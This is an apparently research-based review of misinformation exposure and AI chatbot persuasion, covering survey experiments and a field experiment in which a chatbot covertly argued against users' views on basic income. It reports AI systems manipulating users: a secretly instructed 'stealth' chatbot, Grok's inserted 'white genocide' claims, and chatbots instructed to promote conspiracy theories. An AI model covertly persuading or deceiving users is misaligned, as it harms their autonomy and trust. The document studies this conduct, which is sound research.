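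Slashdot's *Facebook Studies the Spread of 'Vaccine Hesitancy'* summarizes documents about Facebook's own research, which The Washington Post obtained. Early findings suggested that much content within the platform's rules might be causing harm in certain communities. A count of fake news would also miss the stories about rare blood clots that an unvaccinated man called "very off-putting" in an interview for *Understanding COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in Ethnic Minorities Groups in the UK*, after saying that social media had not influenced him at all.

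Trusted sources can also help a false claim last longer. The review *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* gives the example of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Researchers discredited the paper long ago, but opponents of vaccination still use it. A list of unreliable sources would not include *The Lancet*, or a newspaper that had unknowingly printed a misleading story written by AI.

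In the Scientific American essay *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand argue that platforms' policies overlook the same kind of content. Platforms often exempt politicians from fact-checking and give low priority to checking mainstream outlets, although these sources have the largest audiences.

The vaccine result may not carry over to elections. In early 2021 the vaccines were new and many people had yet to decide about them, whereas most voters have known for years which party they prefer. In the Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?*, Allen said that political content has "very small effects" on attitudes and voting. High reach would still make the total effect larger than that of fringe content, but the effect per person might be close to zero.

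### The dispute over how much misinformation matters

In June 2024, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued in a *Nature* commentary that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Budak and colleagues' review appeared in the same issue. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument, disputing the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it does not cause important behavior.

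The two sides disagree less about how rare misinformation is than they seem to. Ecker and colleagues say misinformation is common enough to matter under "reasonably inclusive definitions". Jon Roozenbeek, one of Ecker's co-authors, accepts that if the word means only fabricated news, "you don't really see it very much", according to a feature published by the Pulitzer Center. Budak and colleagues say journalists and politicians often spread viral falsehoods to far larger audiences than the falsehoods reach directly online, and they call the mainstream media a key way that broad audiences encounter false claims.

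The disagreement about causes is more serious. Altay and Mercier (2026) reply in *Misinformation is a symptom* that misinformation shapes which false beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism, but that this does not show it makes them refuse vaccines. They think people accept such claims because of deeper problems, including polarization and mistrust. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) answer in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that misinformation can also worsen the social problems that make people receptive to more of it. They want estimates to include these indirect effects.

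Allen, Watts and Rand's first experiment is some evidence against the view that misinformation is purely a symptom. It randomly assigned who saw a false item, so prior mistrust cannot explain the difference between the groups. Exposure lowered a stated intention by 1.5 points, and the drop did not depend on people's earlier intentions. But the drop was small and measured moments after exposure, so the deeper causes Altay and Mercier describe could still matter a great deal. Nobody has credibly estimated the indirect effects that Tay and colleagues describe. These effects are a reason for uncertainty, but they do not justify a higher estimate until someone can measure them.

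Low exposure averages might also mislead because they can miss false claims that politicians repeat. Someone may hear the same false claim about an election from a candidate, a television host and a neighbor, none of whom links to a fake news site. An experiment with a few headlines cannot reproduce months of such repetition. Allen and Rand point out that Donald Trump's claims of election interference reached large audiences on social and traditional media, and that a mob stormed the Capitol believing the election had been stolen. They don't separate the effect of repetition on that belief from the effect of loyalty to Trump, which would have led many supporters to accept the claim the first time they heard it.

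Open Forum's *The misinformation malaise* says that disinformation campaigns may shift opinion by small amounts that are enough to tip a close election. The arithmetic is correct, since a margin of half a percentage point disappears if 0.25% of voters switch sides. But many other things could also decide a race that close, including rain on election day or an accurate news story. The argument shows that small effects can matter, but it isn't evidence that misinformation had any effect.

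Misinformation may also do harm without changing anyone's vote. Romania annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election amid fears about an influence campaign, and Open Forum treats this as a harm in itself. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes campaigns whose purpose is to make people unsure what is true. An experiment that measures support for a single policy would not detect that kind of harm. But the lack of a measurement is not evidence that the effect is large.

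### Evidence from other regions

Places where misinformation may be the biggest problem are also the least studied. Budak and colleagues report that, as of 2021, Facebook offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70 and had published its rules in only 50. Automated detection also tends to work worse in languages with little digital text. In some countries, people on a free Facebook plan may see little news from anywhere else. Governments can also spread false claims and pressure platforms to leave them up.

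A survey in Kampala, Uganda, produced very different figures from the American ones. In *Misinformation, knowledge and COVID-19 vaccine acceptance*, 89.7% of 542 health workers and members of the public said they had heard rumors about harmful effects of COVID-19 vaccines. Nearly half thought the rumors were at least somewhat true, and 55% said the rumors had made them reluctant to be vaccinated. These figures are self-reported, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

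The 89.7% figure for Uganda measures reach, so it doesn't show that exposure is less concentrated there. Reach was also high in the American Twitter panel, even though 1% of people had most of the exposures. To compare the two countries, researchers would need to know how often each person in Kampala heard the rumors.

The consequences were much graver in Samoa. In July 2018 two children died after nurses mistakenly mixed a measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* recounts how local opponents of vaccination used the deaths on Facebook to discourage others from vaccinating. Measles vaccination coverage fell to 31%, and an outbreak the next year caused over 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of 200,000 people. As in the Tribune's story, the deaths that started the scare were real. The government's months-long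 suspension of the vaccination program also contributed to the fall in coverage.

There have been few experiments. Budak and colleagues cite one from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people who stopped using Facebook came to think less well of members of other groups, the reverse of what critics of social media would expect. Pasquetto and colleagues add that emigrant communities in Western countries face influence campaigns from both their old and new countries, which often mix false claims with verifiable ones. So "outside the West" poorly describes the gap in the evidence, because much of this content circulates within countries that researchers have studied closely.

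### Which parts of the finding survive

The finding that exposure is concentrated holds for the content researchers measured, which is links to a known set of untrustworthy sites, mostly in the United States. Budak and colleagues expect it to extend to Britain, France and Germany, where traffic to such sites is low. For other kinds of content, the evidence is weaker or points the other way.

| Content | Is exposure low? | Is it concentrated in a few people? |
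|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites, United States | Yes | Yes |
| Fake news sites, Britain, France and Germany | Yes | Probably |
| Misleading stories in mainstream outlets | No, for the most viewed stories | Unlikely for those stories |
| False statements by leading politicians | Probably not | Unlikely when television carries them |
| False images, videos and private messages | Unknown | Unknown |
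| Most kinds of misinformation in other regions | Probably higher | Unknown |

Exposure to misleading mainstream stories is probably less concentrated than exposure to fringe misinformation, but the Facebook data can't confirm this because they show how many people saw each link, not how many links each person saw. A few heavy news readers may have seen dozens of discouraging stories about vaccines while most users saw one or two. Even so, a headline that reaches a fifth of users reaches far more people than a fringe audience.

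Where a message appears matters more for a persuasion estimate than whether it is false. If it appears only on a site that 1% of people visit heavily, most of its exposures are repeats, often to people who already agree. The estimate must use a much larger audience if a national newspaper or a presidential candidate repeats the message, and many people in that audience have not made up their minds.

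## How persuasive AI is in survey experiments

A persuasion estimate depends on how many people receive a message and how much it persuades them. For AI, nearly all the evidence on the second factor comes from forced-exposure experiments.

### How the experiments work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three of these experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular side. Conversations could last from two to ten turns, with each turn made up of one message from the participant and one reply. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared the two groups' average final ratings. In one experiment,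 they asked participants for their opinions again a month later.

Experiments need a control group because people's answers can change when they are asked the same question twice. If the average rating rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 10 points, not 12. Some researchers give the control group a placebo conversation on a harmless subject, such as the chat about autumn that Velez and colleagues used.

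Researchers report many of their results in "percentage points", but they use the term for two different things. In the British experiments, a 10-point effect means that the average rating moved a tenth of the way along the scale. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it means that ten more people in every hundred ended up supporting the policy. The two measures can give very different numbers for the same conversations. The openly persuasive conversation that Velez and colleagues tested moved the average answer by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's range. When they treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 points. Only the vote figure can go into the basic formula as a number of people moved, because a 10-point rise in average agreement might mean that many people warmed slightly to a policy they still oppose.

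### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the British experiments, chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised that to 10.6, the best result of the eight strategies. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a method based on listening and sharing personal experiences. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

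Some participants read a 200-word message by the same AI model instead of talking to it. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. This matters for misinformation because people can see a message in a feed without agreeing to a conversation, though people scrolling past it would pay far less attention than these participants did.

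Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training aimed at persuasion could add more. The researchers built a model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need a leading company's best model.

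The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, but that trade-off may be weakening. The chatbot tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the British experiments, yet 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

The advantage of facts also varies between models. When Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction about facts to newer models, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters, and the effect fell by more than half when the chatbots were not allowed to use facts and evidence, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Chen and colleagues suspect that this result overstates the role of facts, because forbidding a chatbot to use them may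 make it a worse conversation partner in other ways.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed people's views in all three countries, so the effect isn't limited to American politics. The researchers compared its size with the effects of political advertisements in earlier experiments, but the comparison is rough because those experiments had different participants and settings.

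Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos in a single experiment in August 2025, with 12,988 participants. The results on in-state tuition (20 points for chatbots, 13.5 for a campaign video) come from this experiment. The chatbots also argued against a $15 minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the video on that issue with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate of the video's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants, which gave 5.9 points.

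The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, or at most about 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace, while the median chatbot wrote 614 words. The comparison therefore shows that a long, interactive argument is more persuasive than a short advertisement, but not how much of the difference comes from AI and how much from length.

### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference between AI and human persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, effectively zero. The newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several used GPT-3.

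Newer models have moved ahead of humans. In the 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The figures below are on the 0–100 agreement scale.

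| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made 54% more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

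The AI's advantage came mostly from producing more text. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Debaters cannot type six times faster, so practice is unlikely to close the gap in text. The result may not carry over to door-to-door canvassing, because people can talk much faster than they type.

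Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The proportion of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. An AI would therefore lose little by inventing evidence, at least within a single conversation.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's survey answers doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change behavior, with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization. A conversation with an AI raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment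 and 19.7 in the other.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). The fact-heavy strategy was the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that combined all the strategies). If this holds elsewhere, rankings of models or strategies by their effect on opinions are a poor guide to which would be most dangerous in practice.

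Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. This difference matters when a few people see most of the misinformation. A chatbot may have little room to change the opinions of someone who visits partisan fake news sites every day, but it could still persuade them to act. However, signing a petition takes very little effort, and the experiments don't show that a chatbot could push people into refusing a vaccine or attacking someone.

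AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. People who talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while people who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave under 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and could detect no remaining effect from either kind of conversation.

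### Personalized messages

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern microtargeting, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about each recipient. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving chatbots a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models on this information and on personal details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. Based on the association between claims and persuasion, a chatbot would gain about as much by including one or two extra facts.

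Responding to the individual may still help persuade people. Every chatbot in these experiments, personalized or not, could read and answer what the participant wrote. The experiments measured how much more persuasive a chatbot became when it also had personal data about the participant, and the gain was small. Personal data might help static messages more, since they can't adapt in this way, although Velez and colleagues cite research on microtargeted messages that also points to modest effects.

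### Decay and accumulation

Most experiments measure opinion within minutes of the conversation, when the effect is largest. Several teams have contacted participants again.

| What changed opinion | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to praise social media | 3 weeks | 60% | Velez and colleagues |
| Chatbots arguing about candidates | Weeks | About a third | PsyPost |
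| GPT-4o arguing about British politics | 1 month | 36–42% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| AI arguing about British policy | 5–10 months | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Humans arguing about British policy | 5–10 months | 5% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

In the longest follow-up, ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is a reason to think the original shifts were partly real, since people who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to repeat it.

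Persuasive effects seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly. About 60% of the effect disappears in the first month, and if that rate continued, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The estimates come from different experiments with different participants, so the shape of the curve is uncertain. Still, any figure for how much of an effect survives has to specify the time since exposure. A campaign keeps most of its effect if it reaches people a week before an election, but perhaps a seventh if it reaches them the previous winter.

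The cumulative effect of repeated exposure is much harder to measure. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people articles about marijuana legalization in one or both of two surveys a week apart. Across their experiments, the effect of a short article or video clip could last up to a week. They concluded that detecting any extra effect from a second article would take an unrealistic number of participants. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size. If a first article moves opinion by 3 points and a second adds 1, detecting the second effect takes roughly nine times as many people as detecting the first.

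The older studies that Baum and colleagues review had mixed results on repeated exposure. In one, a second partisan editorial moved people further, but by less than the first. In another, repetition added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated AI conversations among the questions that still need testing. An estimate that multiplies one conversation's effect by the number of conversations has no experimental support.

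### Who changes their mind

Chatbots can persuade people who initially disagree with them. In the comparison with experts, 48% of those who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to different groups of humans. Some would have switched to support after any conversation, so the AI's 16.5-point lead is more informative than the 48%.

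In a second experiment with 6,157 participants, Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue only against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the least (11.8). All four models were roughly twice as effective when they argued for the side that Democrats tend to favor, but that may be specific to these two issues or these participants. Velez and colleagues found the reverse on universal basic income, where supporters moved almost twice as far towards opposition as opponents moved towards support.

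There is less evidence about uncommitted people, whom campaigns most want to reach. Chen and colleagues' second experiment left them out because it did not allow neutral answers. Velez and colleagues found that the overt conversation had, if anything, a larger effect on people near the middle of the scale, though the result depended on how they analyzed the data.

Conspiracy believers matter here because many of them probably also consume a lot of misinformation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 of them to discuss a theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80% sure to 64%. The reduction lasted at least two months, whereas shifts in political opinions had shrunk by more than half within one month.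 One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory rests on factual claims that evidence can undermine, while views on taxes or immigration also rest on values and party loyalty, which people soon encounter again in the news.

Other trials support the result. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues substantially reduced belief among 1,224 American adults, even though these theories are centuries old and often tied to religious or ethnic identity. *AI Trials Observatory*, a review that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg update as new trials appear, reports an average reduction in belief in conspiracy theories of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials in its November 2026 release. Velez and colleagues cite this figure, which is larger than the effect of their own overt conversation on basic income.

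The chatbots moved these people towards accuracy because researchers had instructed the chatbots to do so. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to. Telling them to use only accurate information sharply reduced this effect, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed it. Chatbots with no instruction to persuade also seem to make people's beliefs more accurate. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in Britain, in which talking to AI strengthened true beliefs and weakened false ones as much as searching the web did.

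Heavy consumers of misinformation may have more to gain from a chatbot than to lose, because someone who is already 90% sure of a falsehood can move only 10 points further towards it but 90 points away. This argument leaves out the risk that a chatbot might encourage a believer to act on the falsehood. It also assumes that heavy consumers would talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. The conspiracy trials recruited people by what they said they believed, not by what they read online, and everyone in them had agreed to take a survey.

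### What a paid conversation cannot show

Because they assign participants at random, these experiments provide strong evidence of how much a conversation changes opinion once somebody is paying attention. Participants did pay attention. In the British experiments, they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, although they could have left after two turns without losing their fee.

Even within this design, the result depends on who takes part. Velez and colleagues ran a separate experiment on basic income with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. One conversation moved their views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters in the main study. Practiced survey-takers may be more willing to engage with an argument a researcher shows them.

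The experiments also leave out most of what surrounds persuasion in politics, such as opponents who answer back and warnings about the messenger. Telling people that a message comes from AI has so far made little difference. Disclosing that it aims to persuade does reduce persuasion, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, and in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief AI literacy lesson made people harder to persuade. Suspicion doesn't protect people completely, though. In the overt conversation about basic income, the chatbot persuaded people even though they were far more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to.

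Most importantly, when researchers assign people to talk to a chatbot, they cannot learn who would have chosen to talk to one. Hardly anyone who saw the Meta advertisement for a political chatbot went on to talk to it. Velez and colleagues expect the people who bring up politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

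## How much AI persuades in ordinary use

Velez and colleagues ran their field experiment to measure how far a chatbot moves opinion when nobody has asked its users to discuss politics. They were mainly worried that a company might quietly instruct its own chatbot to push a view. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims were so blatant, but a subtler chatbot might go undetected for months.

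### The eight-week experiment

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first spent four weeks using an assistant run by the researchers and much like ChatGPT or Claude. This gave them time to get used to it, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

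| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view on universal basic income when the subject came up naturally | Autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, on basic income |

The chatbot gave supporters of a basic income arguments against it and opponents arguments for it. It could raise the subject only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only if an opening arose. Participants could talk about anything they liked and earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

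Basic income should have been an easy subject for the chatbot to change minds on. Politicians seldom discuss it, so few Americans have firm views. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, since their products might eliminate jobs.

The stealth group shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the open conversation produced a shift of 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On the yes-or-no vote about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points and the stealth chatbot a shift of 1 point. The stealth chatbot's true effect on that vote could easily be zero, since the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

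Participants also answered one question about basic income every week. The stealth group did not differ detectably from the others in any of the seven weekly surveys, and the gap showed no sign of growing. If the effects of small nudges had been adding up, they would most likely have shown in the later surveys.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Part of the gap exists because people in the stealth group often didn't see the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers therefore gave everyone in the experiment, including the comparison groups, a daily economics story and some suggested topics about money. Exposure then rose to 60%, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace.

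When the chatbot mentioned the topic, it did not always argue for its assigned side. When it argued against basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this increase gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received an argument, assuming the chatbot had no effect on those who did not.

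Missing exposure accounts for a factor of about 2, and the weaker message accounts for a factor of about 5 (0.068 for the passing remarks against 0.36 for the open conversation). Opinion would have moved by 0.068 if the chatbot had made its passing remarks to everyone, and by roughly 0.18 if it had held the open conversation with only the half it did reach. On these figures, the weak message reduced the effect more than the missing audience did, but the split is imprecise. The interval around 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136, and at the top of that range the open conversation would be only 2.6 times as strong.

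Length can explain only part of why the stealth message was weaker. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. But stealth participants who encountered any argument had nearly three such conversations on average, or roughly 150 words in all. They saw about 70% as many words as open participants, yet the effect was only a fifth as large. People in the open conversation could also object and get an answer, and they gave it their full attention.

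Timing probably matters too. The final survey measured the open conversation's effect minutes afterwards, while some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, about twice the figure for the whole group. That would cut the remaining gap from a factor of 5 to about 2.6. However, those people were not a random subset, and many may not have received an argument in those 24 hours, because by one measure the chatbot made the argument in only 11% of openings.

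An earlier test on the same platform falls between the two results. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income. Participants weren't told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but they all discussed the subject at length. Nine weeks after the instruction to praise social media ended, the effect was 0.03 standard deviations and no longer distinguishable from zero.

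### Why more openings did not mean more persuasion

Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities for persuasion (the top third) had, on average, about one more persuasive conversation than those in the bottom third, but their views did not shift any more.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief remark in a conversation about something else is a weak treatment, so a second one adds little. People who often discuss the economy may also have firmer opinions about it. But the experiment was too small to show whether repeated conversations add to the effect. Stealth participants averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034, or just under 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation added the same amount, the top third should have moved about 0.03 further than the bottom third. The estimate for the whole stealth group has a margin of error of about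 0.035, and a comparison between thirds is less precise. The flat result is therefore consistent both with repeats adding nothing and with repeats adding as much as the first conversation did.

### What users noticed

The stealth chatbot raised users' suspicions more than it changed their opinions. Compared with the control group, its users rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" and 0.12 higher on feeling biased, and both shifts were more than three times as large as the shift in opinion. Its users were also less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each.

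Velez and colleagues think this gives companies a commercial reason not to manipulate their users. The open conversation aroused far more suspicion (1.55 standard deviations on "trying to persuade"), so a company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would presumably lose more goodwill. They also took the messages that had led the stealth chatbot to mention basic income, generated openly persuasive replies to them, and scored both versions with a model that predicts which reply users will prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the open reply brought up basic income.

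It is hard to say how much this would cost a real company. The stealth group trusted the platform as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But this is weak evidence that a manipulative company would keep its users, because the $4 a week gave people a reason to stay that ordinary users don't have. Survey answers are also weak evidence of a backlash, since people who say they would rather stop using something often carry on. Someone with years of saved conversations might put up with a little bias.

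### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when the user raises the subject. On the experimental platform, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5% were about everyday money and work. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company using the same method to change minds about abortion would have had about one opportunity for every 45 on economic problems.

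The best data on a commercial chatbot come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% (about 25 conversations) asked whom or what to vote for. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75%.

Estimates of political use vary tenfold because analysts define it differently. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, puts politics at about half a percent of conversations, level with home furnishing and 66th of 189 topics. It assigns each conversation one main topic, whereas the 5.75% estimate includes every conversation that touches on a political subject, such as a student's question about housing policy.

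These shares rise steeply during elections. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

| Period in 2026 | What analysts counted | Share of conversations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | Politics as the main topic, Claude | About 0.5% | Free Systems |
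| August–September | Midterm elections, experimental platform | 0.74% | Velez and colleagues |
| Late September | Elections or voting, Claude | 0.51% | Anthropic |
| Late September | Any political or social issue, Claude | 5.75% | Anthropic |
| Election Day | Elections or voting, Claude | Over 5% | Anthropic |
| Election Day | Any political or social issue, Claude | About 10% | Anthropic |

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from surveys in spring 2026 that about 4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, a study of user conversations by the analytics firm Evertune, found that between 70% and 85% of the people who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's in ways that affect how much they discuss politics, and OpenAI's figures would be more useful.

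### Whether the users are a narrow group

Anthropic counts conversations rather than users, so its figures don't show how many people discuss elections. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week and 0.51% of all conversations are about elections. That could mean that about 5% of users asked one election question each, which would be a broad audience with little exposure per person. It could also mean that about 0.5% of users talked about nothing else, which would resemble the concentrated audience for fake news.

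Survey evidence favors the first. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) describes a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. Common uses included looking up candidates' positions and checking facts. About half of American adults use chatbots at all, so around one user in six asks about elections. The 8% figure is about half the share of adults who visited an untrustworthy website around the 2024 election. But nobody has published figures on how many political conversations each person has, so it is unknown how concentrated those conversations are.

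The people in news reports are engaged, but journalists look for people with a story to tell, so these accounts are weak evidence about the typical user. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. He first explained that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's movement. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by his criteria. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the mayoral runoff, and Claude recommended the incumbent. Both users had settled their values before they began.

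Free Systems offers some indirect evidence. In states that held primaries in May, the share of Claude conversations about politics rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later. The rise was largest in Oregon, which also had the highest turnout. Chatbot use seems to follow voting, and primary voters are among the most engaged citizens. The comparison covers only eight states with May primaries.

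*Use AI This Election*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a writer who usually spends an hour or so researching local races, argues that AI makes this so much faster that people who used to skip it might start. If so, chatbots would also reach people who know less about politics and are easier to persuade.

Chatbot users tend to want information, whereas heavy consumers of fake news mostly read about national politics, where they already have a side. Only 3% of the political conversations that Free Systems examined ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic reports that requests for help deciding were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Zaller's theory implies that a committed partisan who would dismiss a chatbot's case against their presidential candidate may know too little to resist its case against a county judge.

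Selective exposure, seeking out content one already agrees with, could still occur within a conversation with a chatbot. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that fits a user's leanings, so that people leave more confident without having learned much. That would harden opinions but change few votes. It is unclear whether chatbots favor one side overall. In Hsu's New York Times article, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, researchers studying the answers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias.

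### Limits of the experiment

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would usually be. People's views on basic income should be easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. The weekly payments and the added economic topics also created opportunities for persuasion that ordinary use would not.

Other features of the experiment limited the chatbot's persuasiveness. The researchers kept their instruction to the model restrained to avoid suspicion, and they did not train it to be more persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. A company could also influence answers through the sources its chatbot consults, or tilt them to the left or right across hundreds of subjects, but the experiment tested neither.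 A general tilt would create many more opportunities to persuade, though it would also give outside auditors more to detect.

The experiment also can't show how long the effect on views about basic income lasted. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

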